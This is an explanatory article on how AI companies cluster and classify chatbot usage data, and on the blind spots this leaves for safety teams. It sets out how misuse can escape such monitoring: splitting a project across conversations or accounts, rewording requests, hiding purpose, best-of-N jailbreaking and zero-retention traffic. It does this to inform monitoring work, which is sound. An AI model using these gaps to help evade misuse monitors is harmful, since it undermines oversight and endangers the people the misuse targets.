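# How clustering of AI usage data shapes which risks safety teams can see

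## How labs summarise usage without reading every conversation

Usage clustering lets AI companies study what people do with their chatbots without having staff read the conversations. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation in a sample, an algorithm groups the summaries by meaning, and a language model then names each group. Safety teams, outside researchers and sometimes the public see the names and sizes of the groups. The best-documented system belongs to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, according to a notice dated 24 August 2026 on the original announcement (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024). OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also summarise usage automatically, sometimes without clustering.

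Someone who works from group names can notice a harm only if a name refers to it or hints at it. The steps that produce the names therefore strongly affect which risks a safety team notices.

AI services can receive too many messages for people to read them all. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day around the time of OpenAI's 2025 usage study. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each message could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take about 870,000 reviewers. Using a model to process conversations is cheap by comparison. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 in 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

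Labs also give other reasons for not reading every conversation. People share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots, and protecting it conflicts with learning how they use the product. Reviewing conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Companies also hesitate to release usage data because it would reveal information about their customers to competitors, which partly explains why outsiders have mostly had to rely on aggregates.

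The argument for clustering most relevant to safety is that it could, in principle, reveal kinds of misuse that nobody predicted. Before a release, companies run benchmarks and "red-teaming" exercises, in which testers play the part of attackers, but both can test only for problems that somebody thought of. Clustering groups real conversations without a list of expected problems. Anthropic ran Clio to look for unexpected misuse after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that clustering is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

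### One conversation through the pipeline

The process starts with a sample of conversations and a question to ask about each. Anthropic calls the question and its answer a *facet*. A short program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns in a conversation. A model determines others, such as which languages the conversation uses, what task the user wants done, or how concerning the exchange is on a scale from 1 to 5.

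Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the steps with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations that its creators collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models. Because the data is public, they could print the original text beside the result. One user typed, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user was giving a language model extra training, and the job was using too much of the graphics processor.

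The facet here was the user's overall request, which the model summarised as wanting code or advice to "reduce GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model". This is a fair reading, but it omits the specific command the user was running, and the later steps use only this summary. Another example in the same table contains a slightly larger error. A user wanted a caption for a clip on why small businesses should use *video* marketing, and the model wrote *digital* marketing in its summary.

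Next, a much smaller model converts the summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so every summary becomes a point in 768-dimensional space. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a sentence about graphics processors and fine-tuning should land near others about building language models.

An algorithm called *k-means* then divides the points into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, beforehand. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, known as the *centroid*, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres or leaves it unchanged. Every conversation ends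 up in exactly one cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. In Clio, k can run to many thousands, and Tamkin and colleagues regard the clusters as neighbourhoods with no sharp natural borders between them.

A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a *cluster label*, which consists of a short name and a two-sentence description. The cluster containing the graphics-processor question is named "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". In research use, the system also discards any cluster below a *minimum cluster size*, which is a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts.

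Thousands of labels are still too many to browse, so the system arranges them in a *hierarchy*, with clusters grouped under broader clusters. The WildChat run had three levels:

| Stage | What stands for the conversation |
|---|---|
| Summary | A request for help to reduce GPU consumption when fine-tuning a language model |
| Base cluster | "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation" |
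| Middle cluster | "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models" |
| Top cluster | "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" |

The top heading could cover almost anything. In the same table, it also includes a user's request for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". An analyst who starts from the top, as is natural with a hierarchy, has to open this heading to learn that it contains questions about philosophy and graphics processors. This matters little when the questions are harmless. Harmful requests go through the same steps, although Anthropic's labelling prompts instruct the model to be specific about harmful material.

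Analysts can also colour the map of clusters by a second facet, such as the concern score or the share of conversations in which Claude refused, so that a cluster with a dull name may still stand out.

### Categories from the data and categories written in advance

Clio does what one can call open clustering, in which the categories come from the data. The other kind of system uses *classifiers*, models that sort conversations into categories fixed in advance. Examples include a content filter that returns "policy violation" or "no violation" and a model that picks one of several hundred work activities.

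A fixed category keeps its meaning from month to month, so a company can track its *prevalence*, the share of all conversations that have a given property. People can also label a sample by hand to measure the classifier's *recall*, the share of real cases that it finds, and *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real. But a harm without its own category goes into a neighbouring category or into "other". Open clustering doesn't need a predefined list of categories, but its categories shift from run to run, and there is no standing definition to check them against.

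OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used fixed classifiers to analyse about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The HBS AI Institute notes that no one on the research team saw what users had written. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper on privacy attacks, OpenAI's software first strips out personal details, and five classifiers built on language models then assign labels from set lists. The longest list has 333 entries and comes from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users.

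Google's ATLAS appears to be a similar system. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million de-identified interactions with Google's Gemini models, using "established and bespoke classification methods". The study matched the interactions to more than 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks, again from official lists, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* (2026). The system first produces some kind of summary, but Annamalai and colleagues could not establish whether this is free text, as in Clio, or a choice among set labels. The published categories are fixed in either case. Microsoft took the same approach to its workplace assistant in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which sorts 105,000 conversations by O\*NET work activity in what Microsoft calls an "eyes-off" environment, where no one can see the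 raw data.

Lists of job tasks describe legitimate work, so a request to draft a fraudulent invoice would presumably count as bookkeeping or business writing. Nothing in the resulting table would distinguish it from legitimate requests. This is not a flaw in an economic study, but it means that a safety team could learn very little about misuse from the published figures, however large the sample.

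*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, combines the two approaches, predefined categories and open clustering. It began with more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 that an earlier classifier had labelled as health and fitness. Software removed personal details, and a model summarised each conversation. A classifier then assigned each conversation to one of twelve intents that Microsoft's clinicians had defined. Within each intent, a language model received batches of summaries and grouped them by what the user was trying to get done. This second stage is open clustering without k-means, since the same model forms the groups and names them.

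The largest intent, general health information, accounted for over 40% of conversations. The two largest clusters within it concern how specific treatments work (18.8%) and the causes, symptoms and risk factors of diseases (11.9%). Costa-Gomes and colleagues infer from these clusters that some of the users were asking about themselves, which the classifier's label alone would not suggest. They therefore treat their figure for personal health questions, nearly one in five conversations, as a lower bound.

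The study's list of intents has no category for self-harm or acute crisis, a gap that matters for safety. The study describes its "Emotional Wellbeing" intent in terms of coping strategies, stress management and behavioural health practices. Conversations about self-harm or acute crisis would have to go under wellbeing, symptoms, or one of the two leftover categories that the study does not analyse, "Other Health / Fitness Intent" and "Not Health". Clustering could still reveal these conversations if one intent contained enough of them to form a group, but none of the five largest wellbeing clusters mentions them by name.

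A company can use more than one family of methods. Google also has an open clustering system, Urania, which offers *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that removing any one record changes the output little (designers usually achieve this by adding noise). *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to conversations in which people asked a Google model to make or edit images, because the researchers could not view the images or conversations. *SHIP* (2026) contrasts Clio and Urania with the "structured approaches" of OpenAI and Google, then proposes a hybrid that builds a taxonomy partly from the data and releases a table researchers can query repeatedly. On WildChat, the hybrid's accuracy on questions with definite answers was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best rival system.

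Anthropic's own tool relies only partly on open clustering. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the system clusters answers to open-ended questions but tallies answers to multiple-choice and numeric ones, so each of the tallied questions is in practice a fixed classifier. The appendix advises researchers to measure prevalence with categorical classifiers and to use clusters for a qualitative sense of what each category contains. This division seems right, and it is close to what Microsoft did with health. It also means that the size of an open cluster is weak evidence of how common a harm is, even when the label is accurate.

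### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic runs its system in two modes, depending on who will see the results. In a *research run*, Anthropic instructs the model to leave private details out of both the summaries and the cluster labels. The system drops clusters below the minimum size, and a final automated check deletes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Staff who use the results see only aggregates.

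A *safety run*, by contrast, is meant to find accounts that break Anthropic's rules. Tamkin and colleagues state that these runs omit both the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and that authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of people have access. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read the flagged conversations, but Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone. The paper's research results cover individual users of Claude.ai and leave out business customers, while safety runs also include some traffic from developers who build on Claude through its programming interface. Both exclude some organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data.

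A small ring of abusive accounts could therefore appear in a safety run and be missing from a research run on the same conversations. Outside researchers who find no sign of some misuse in the published clusters cannot conclude that Anthropic's safety staff haven't seen it.

Anthropic appears to have kept this arrangement. Its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, which postdates the paper and refers to it, describes "a different version of Clio" for safety work, with results that staff can link to accounts. The August 2026 appendix repeats that nobody, including Anthropic's employees, sees the underlying conversations in research use. It covers safety runs in much less detail, and its privacy threat model expressly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool. The 2024 paper therefore remains the best evidence on whether safety runs still omit the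 same two protections.

The 2026 documents describe a path from one mode to the other. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports on a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. Some of the resulting clusters described activity that Anthropic prohibits. The company's standard practice is to pass such aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The aggregates can alert the team to a kind of misuse, but they are not linked to accounts, so finding the people responsible would presumably take a separate safety run or some other investigation.

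## Which conversations are sampled and what is asked about each

A usage study can miss a harm before any clustering starts. The conversations that contain it may come from a product the study excludes, or the random sample may not include them. Even if they are sampled, the model's summaries may describe something other than the harmful part.

### Traffic outside the sample

The Clio paper's published results cover only individual users of Claude.ai, and Anthropic left out much the same traffic from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai, and METR received results from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic excluded business plans and traffic from its programming interface (API). The Claude Code sample was further limited to people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. People who knowingly break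 the rules may be less likely to agree, which would make misuse look rarer than it is.

The API matters because developers can use it to send thousands of requests without anyone typing them, which would suit a large spam or fraud operation. Some published studies cover it. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from both Claude.ai and the API for a March report on the economics of Claude use. The ten most common work tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, partly because coding was moving to the API. A study of Claude.ai alone could mistake such a move for a change in what people do with AI, and it could make the same mistake if a kind of misuse moved to the API.

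Even when a study includes API traffic, analysts learn less from it than from chats. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic had to study each action in isolation because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. One cluster was called "Implement API key exfiltration backdoors disguised as legitimate development features", which sounds like an attack. Anthropic believes that many such clusters are security tests, but it couldn't tell from the calls alone.

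Some organisations have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but clustering needs stored conversations and so can't include this traffic. The loss is greatest for misuse that only a series of requests would reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A provider that discards each attempt immediately can't connect it to the others.

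Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, including for organisations that previously had no retention. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise that followed. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a customer can keep the records of its Claude use in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the use of stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

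The announcement doesn't give the length of the window, and an attack that unfolds over a longer period could escape notice. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use two of the covered models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, with no retention, so Anthropic had no stored records of that traffic to search for patterns. EFS reached public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

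EFS seems well suited to a bank whose access key has been stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief and knows what its staff normally do. It is a weaker check on a customer that is responsible for the misuse, because that customer receives the warning. The announcement doesn't mention pooling records between customers. If they aren't pooled, a campaign that used keys stolen from ten companies would produce ten separate sets of flags, each sent to a different security team. The signals Anthropic lists are also types of misuse it already knows about. EFS therefore fills part of the gap that zero retention leaves, but it probably does little to reveal misuse that nobody predicted.

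### Two ways to draw a sample

Tamkin and colleagues sampled data for Clio in two ways, by conversation and by reply, and the choice affects how common a harm appears. Sampling by conversation gives every conversation the same chance of selection, and the model receives the whole transcript so far. Sampling by reply draws at random from Claude's individual replies. If several come from one conversation, the system keeps only the latest, and the model receives the transcript up to that reply.

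Sampling by reply gives long conversations more weight. If the system draws a small fraction *s* of all replies, a conversation with *m* replies enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*, which is roughly *m* × *s*. A conversation with twenty replies is about twenty times as likely to appear as one with a single reply. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a drawn-out form of misuse and have ten replies each, while all the others have two. The misuse would make up 1% of a sample drawn by conversation and nearly 5% of one drawn by reply. A harm that takes only one exchange would be underrepresented for the same reason.

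Sampling by reply also cuts each conversation off at the sampled reply. If the draw picks one reply out of twenty, the model receives about half the conversation on average and has a 1-in-20 chance of receiving the end. A user who spends nineteen turns on an innocent story and makes a harmful request in the twentieth would usually look harmless. The extra weight on long conversations doesn't help, because the final reply is no more likely to be drawn than any other.

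Tamkin and colleagues sampled by conversation for their overview of Claude.ai use and for their comparison with Anthropic's safety classifiers. For their comparison of languages, which covered about 2.3 million conversations, they sampled by reply, which gives longer conversations more weight. Anthropic's study of agents sampled tool calls, and Anthropic notes that this similarly over-represents work with many calls in a row. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but coding agents often make many in a row.

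### The chance of catching a rare case

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all conversations involves some harm. A conversation drawn at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of not being a case, so *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this to a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations and to one that occurs in one in 100,000. Each study in the 2026 pilot used about 250,000 conversations, and Clio's overview of Claude.ai used 1,000,000.

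| Sample size | Expected cases at one in a million | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 92% |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

An analyst would need to sample about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of including a harm that occurs in one conversation in a million. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would still have about ten cases daily. An analyst who could recognise every case and found none in 250,000 conversations could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of about twelve per million.

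These figures are somewhat too high. The formula assumes that the harm is spread evenly over the period, but the overview of Claude.ai drew only on conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024. A scheme that ran for one weekend in November could not have appeared in it. An analyst is even less likely to notice the harm, because a single case doesn't make a cluster.

### The screener

Analysts studying one subject can narrow the sample before clustering it. Clio's *screener* is a model that answers one question about each conversation with only "Yes" or "No", and Clio drops the conversations that get a "No". Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues used it to find conversations that related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election "at all (even if only loosely)". This loose wording favours recall. It keeps conversations about revising for a civics exam as well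 as those about forging campaign letters, and the clustering can separate them afterwards.

A screener can make a rare harm much easier to find. Suppose one conversation in a hundred concerns US politics, and one in a million involves a particular kind of election fraud. Among the conversations that pass a politics screener, one in 10,000 involves the fraud, so a run on 250,000 of them should contain about 25 cases. An unscreened run of the same size would contain 0.25 cases on average. The screened run contains more because the screener reads 25 million conversations to collect those 250,000. It gives only a one-word answer for each, which takes little compute.

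Someone has to write the screener's question in advance, which brings back part of the problem with fixed categories. A request for two hundred angry comments about a hospital closure might get a "No" even if the user wanted to sway a congressional race. Tamkin and colleagues manually checked the accuracy of Clio's summaries, concern scores and clusters but reported no such check of the screener, so outsiders can't tell how many relevant conversations it removed.

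### Two sentences per conversation

A model answers the facet question for each remaining conversation. Clio's prompt limits open-ended answers to two sentences, forbids proper nouns, and instructs the model to "assume neither good nor bad faith" and to be specific about harmful material. Tamkin and colleagues based their cost estimate on an assumed average of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation and 100 per answer, but a coding session of 50,000 tokens would have to fit into the same two sentences.

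What remains of a conversation therefore depends on the question asked about it. To identify the user's request, the system asks "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" and starts the answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The model completes the sentence, most naturally with a single task. The answer can omit whether Claude complied, how the user reacted, and anything the user mentioned in passing.

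A user might ask for help with a resignation letter and write, halfway through, that they no longer want to live. "Write a resignation letter" would correctly answer the question about the user's request. The same conversation should score 4 out of 5 for concern, because Anthropic's scale gives potential self-harm as an example of that level. But if the other 99 conversations in its cluster were about ordinary letters and each scored 1, the average would be only 1.03, and an analyst looking at a map coloured by average concern would see nothing unusual.

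Asking a different question about the same conversations would group them differently. Tamkin and colleagues mention "What is the user's prompting style?" as one possibility. Grouping by prompting style would presumably bring together messages built from the same template, whatever their subject. That could help safety teams find automated accounts, but it would be a poor way to find requests for drug recipes.

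Small differences in a question's wording also matter. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a poorly phrased question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams practised on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets from the results because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had led to misleading cluster descriptions.

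### How accurate the summaries are

To test the summaries, Tamkin and colleagues had people compare 200 of them with the original conversations. Half the conversations were a random sample from Claude.ai. In the other half, Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the last turn as potentially harmful. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, with 93% in the random half and 98% in the flagged half. That is a difference of roughly seven errors against two, which could easily be chance.

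The main failure was in long conversations about several topics, where the summary sometimes left out requests. The model then tended to keep the more harmful ones, which is the right way to err if the aim is to find misuse. However, the flagged half contained only conversations that the safety tools had already picked out, so the test provides little evidence about harm that those tools miss, which is the harm a safety team would most want clustering to find.

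Anthropic estimated in 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span more than one topic, which would be about 25,000 conversations in a sample of 250,000. Each of these still gets a single description. If someone asks for a soup recipe, a cover letter and a way to track a former partner's phone, the two-sentence description may cover all three, but the conversation still goes into only one cluster, perhaps with the cover letters.

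The 96% figure also applies only to questions about a conversation's topic. The original paper did not validate questions that require a judgement about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic advises against citing its accuracy figures for them. The concern score was tested separately on the same 200 conversations, and its rank correlation with human scores was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Half of those conversations had been flagged, which probably raised the correlation, since obviously harmless and obviously harmful conversations are easy to rank.

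The Clio raters had judged accuracy and completeness together, but a later test by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, separated them. Raters checked summaries of sessions in which Claude operated a computer. They found 96% accurate enough to judge harm, meaning mostly free of invented content, and 98% complete enough. But these summaries ran to a few hundred tokens and came from a more expensive model than Clio's, so two-sentence answers may well be less complete.

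### Questions that force an answer

A badly designed question can also produce false evidence of harm. Anthropic warns that if a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, the model will supply one even when the text gives no basis for it. In its hypothetical example of a facet about users' attitudes to running, the model might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still and therefore dislikes running.

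When the question is about running, the result is only silly. But if the model is asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault every time, and the system will group those faults into clusters with names and sizes. Suppose that 1% of 250,000 conversations contain a real problem. The question would produce 2,500 answers about real problems and 247,500 about trivial or imaginary ones. Almost everything on the analysts' map would be a false alarm, and the real problems could be quite hard to find.

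Anthropic recommends adding an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering. Clio's concern score already has such an option, since a 1 means "not concerning at all". An option like this helps a great deal, but it doesn't solve the problem when real cases are rare. If the model in the example caught every real problem and chose "nothing notable" for 95% of the harmless conversations, it would still report 12,375 false alarms alongside the 2,500 real cases, so about five out of six reported problems would be false.

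The model also does not always use the option when it should. The study of agents offered choices such as "not inferable" for every question. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it answered that no human was involved in an action, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figure for human involvement, 73% of tool calls, as an upper bound. Overreporting human involvement is dangerous for a safety team because it makes agents look better supervised than they are.

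### Harm spread over several conversations

Even a perfect summary of each conversation would miss some harms, because the summarizing model receives only one conversation at a time. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who tells Claude to click a button on a website. This could be a routine test of the site, or part of a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Telling them apart requires knowing how often and where the user does this, which a summary of one click doesn't include.

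Clustering can help if the conversations resemble each other, as when many accounts send nearly identical requests, but it helps much less if someone splits a harmful project into dissimilar parts. For example, a person planning to break into a company's network might ask in separate conversations for a port-scanning script, an explanation of a configuration file, a polite email to a help desk, a tool for compressing files and advice on cloud storage. These requests would probably fall into five different clusters, each full of legitimate work.

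Random sampling makes this kind of misuse even harder to detect. If a study samples one conversation in a hundred, the chance that it includes all five is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. The chance that it includes at least two is about one in a thousand, so linking conversations by account after sampling would rarely help. An analyst looking for this kind of misuse would have to sample accounts and take all the conversations from each.

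Sumers and colleagues' system does something close to this. A model first summarises each interaction. A second step combines hundreds of summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on what the user seems to be doing. The report includes a harm rating and refers to particular interactions that a reviewer can check. The prompt lists known harms but also instructs the model to flag others. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. Only Anthropic's Safeguards team uses this system, which complements Clio's broad view across many users.

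A report on one user could still miss someone who spreads the work over several accounts, and no single company would have the full record of someone who used several companies' models. To address the first problem, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates patterns across many users and interactions with little or no human involvement. At first, the system will look for possible cyber attacks and cover only some of the company's products.

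## How embeddings decide which conversations count as similar

Once each conversation has a short answer, Clio compares the answers' embeddings. Two conversations count as similar if the summariser describes them in similar terms and the embedding model gives those terms similar numbers. Embedding models mostly respond to subject matter, so Clio can place a harmful request among harmless ones on the same subject, far from other requests that would do the same harm.

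### How the model learns what is similar

Clio used a free embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2. Anthropic's 2026 appendix describes the same procedure, embedding followed by k-means, but doesn't name the current model.

According to Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the developers took a language model from Microsoft and trained it further on a billion pairs of sentences that belong together, such as a question and its answer. In each training step, the model receives one sentence, its true partner, and other sentences drawn at random from the dataset. This *contrastive* training adjusts the model so that the sentence's embedding moves closer to its partner's and away from the others.

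The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching numbers in **a** and **b**, across all 768 positions. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, so only their directions matter. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. If both embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**), so a higher cosine means a shorter distance, which is the measure k-means uses.

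The random candidates probably explain why subject matter counts for so much. If the model has to match "How do I reset a router?" with "Hold the button down for ten seconds," the other candidates will mostly be about pasta, mortgages or football, so it can find the right answer from the subject alone. It rarely has to distinguish someone resetting their own router from someone trying to get into a neighbour's. Training therefore rewards the model much more for separating subjects than for separating purposes.

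Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* describes all-mpnet-base-v2 as a general-purpose model and advises users to try several models on their own task, since a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods for Clio but reported no comparison of embedding models.

### The scraper that follows one person

An example with two numbers instead of 768 shows how a harmful conversation can be grouped with the wrong ones. The first number measures how much an answer is about programming, and the second measures how much it is about tracking a person. The values are illustrative, and the numbers in real embeddings don't match topics this neatly. A *scraper* is a script that automatically collects material from websites.

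| Request | Embedding | Cosine with the second request |
|---|---|---|
| Write a scraper that collects prices from online shops | (1, 0) | 0.90 |
| Write a scraper that saves everything one person posts | (0.9, 0.44) | 1 |
| Find a former partner's address | (0, 1) | 0.44 |

If k-means has one centre near the first request and another near the third, the squared distance from the second request is about 0.20 to the programming centre and 1.12 to the tracking centre, so k-means puts it in the programming cluster. Yet the second request could help someone stalk another person, just as the address search could. A reviewer who checked the cluster would find no mistake, because the conversation is about writing a scraper.

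If the facet question had instead asked what the user was trying to achieve, the answer might have been "to keep track of what one person posts", with an embedding of (0.2, 0.98). Its cosine similarity would be 0.98 with the address request and 0.20 with an ordinary programming request. The two tracking requests would then be in the same cluster, and the price scraper would probably move to a cluster about shopping.

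Grouping by purpose works only if the purpose is visible. A journalist, a fan and a stalker could all ask for a script that saves new posts from one public account, in the same words and without giving a reason. The summariser would have to guess the purpose or mark it as unclear. Tamkin and colleagues count this among Clio's fundamental limits, since it can't establish what users want when they disguise their requests. Asking the summariser about purpose is therefore most useful for catching people who are fairly open about what they are doing.

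### Topic against intent

In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) tested all-mpnet-base-v2 and other embedding models on texts that can be sensibly grouped in more than one way. One test used customer messages labeled by the customer's emotion and need. Each trial asked whether a message was closer to one with the same emotion or one with the same need. A model that always followed the question would score 200, and one that ignored it would score 100. All-mpnet-base-v2 necessarily scored 100, because it gives a message the same embedding whatever the question. A model trained to take instructions scored 190.

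Their test on 2,144 *New York Times* articles is more revealing about hidden harms. Each article had labels for its topic and the country where the news happened. A simple classifier could identify the country from the embeddings with 94 to 96% accuracy, yet the embeddings didn't cluster well by country. The researchers then gave more weight to the words that a language model attended to when asked about location. The classifier's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but agreement between the clusters and the countries rose by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale.

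An embedding can therefore contain a clue that has little influence on the clusters, because other differences between the texts are larger. If the same is true of Clio's summaries, a classifier trained on the same embeddings might find harmful conversations that k-means scatters among harmless ones. But someone would first have to label examples of that harm, so the classifier would not help with misuse nobody had predicted.

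In short texts, the phrase that matters most may have only a weak effect on the embedding. All-mpnet-base-v2 computes a set of numbers for each word or piece of a word and then takes a plain average. Luo and Chatziafratis also tested sentences of about 30 words in which the correct label depended on one name or phrase. When they shifted the average towards that phrase, the classifier's accuracy rose by 3 to 11 points. Clio's answers can be about as short, and the phrase that reveals a harm may be only a few words, such as "without her knowledge".

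Clio is less exposed to these problems than a system that embeds whole conversations. Its facet question focuses the summary on one aspect of the conversation before it is embedded, much as an instruction to the embedding model would. But the standard question asks about the user's request, so the summary describes the task and may include the purpose only in passing. Luo and Chatziafratis did not test chatbot summaries or harmful requests, so the size of the effect in Clio is unknown.

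### Negation, tone, slang and other languages

Embedding models are also poor at negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example with a sentence, a paraphrase and a negated version. The paraphrase should be much closer to the original than the negated version is, but most general-purpose models fail this test. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the weakness to how these models learn words from context. Opposites such as "install" and "remove" appear in similar sentences, so they get similar embeddings. To correct this, the paper trains models further on contrasting examples from a language model.

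A negation may be what matters to a safety team, but "monitor a partner's phone with their consent" and "monitor a partner's phone without their consent" could easily fall into the same cluster. Clio's instructions to the summariser include a sample answer in which a user asks how to make anthrax and the AI refuses. An answer in which the AI complied would probably have a similar embedding, though it would be far more urgent.

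Tone and slang are more a problem for the summariser, which rewrites each conversation in plain English, than for the embedding model. If the summariser recognises a slang term for a drug, it can name the drug in the summary, and the embedding model never receives the slang. If it takes the term literally, a request to buy "snow" becomes a question about the weather, and later steps can't correct the error. Tamkin and colleagues list slang and sarcasm as things the summariser may misread, but they give no separate error rate for either. Even an accurate summary can omit a threatening tone, because "write a letter to a neighbour" describes the task whether the letter is friendly or menacing.

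Rewriting in English helps with other languages. Hugging Face lists all-mpnet-base-v2 as an English model, so it would be a poor choice for raw conversations in Georgian or Armenian. Clio gives it English answers instead, and accuracy stayed above 92% in all 15 languages of a synthetic test. But Claude wrote the test conversations, which probably contain less slang and coded language than real ones.

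### Reworded requests

Ignoring differences in wording is also the main strength of this method. *String matching*, the simpler alternative, searches for particular words or phrases. "List 20 keywords for a plumber's website" and "What search terms should a pipe-repair firm rank for?" share only the words "a" and "for", so a string filter based on the first would miss the second, but their embeddings should be close. A spammer can get past a string filter quite easily by rewording each request, but has to change the apparent subject to escape a semantic cluster.

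Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the coordinated abuse schemes they found with Clio used formats that would have evaded simpler string matching. Clio can catch these partly because its summariser removes much of the variation in wording before the embedding step. Summarising can also help group requests in different languages, which a list of English phrases would not match.

Anthropic warns that Claude, which writes the summaries, can split one topic across several clusters by describing the same behaviour in different ways. Suppose a group of fraudsters is producing fake demands for money. If Claude calls half of the demands "debt-collection letters" and the other half "payment reminders", an analyst may find two small, dull clusters instead of one large enough to attract attention.

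### How much the choice of model matters

No published test shows how Clio's clusters would change with a different embedding model. Research on other texts suggests that distances are most consistent across models for texts that are close together. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the distances between the same texts in independently trained models. The correlation between two models' distances was above 0.8 for texts that one model placed close together, but nearly zero for texts far apart.

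Chen and colleagues also prove, under idealised assumptions, that contrastive training makes models agree on short distances between texts, apart from a scale factor. The proof doesn't extend to long distances. This makes sense because the training pairs show which texts belong together but contain little information about whether texts about cooking should be nearer to those about law or music.

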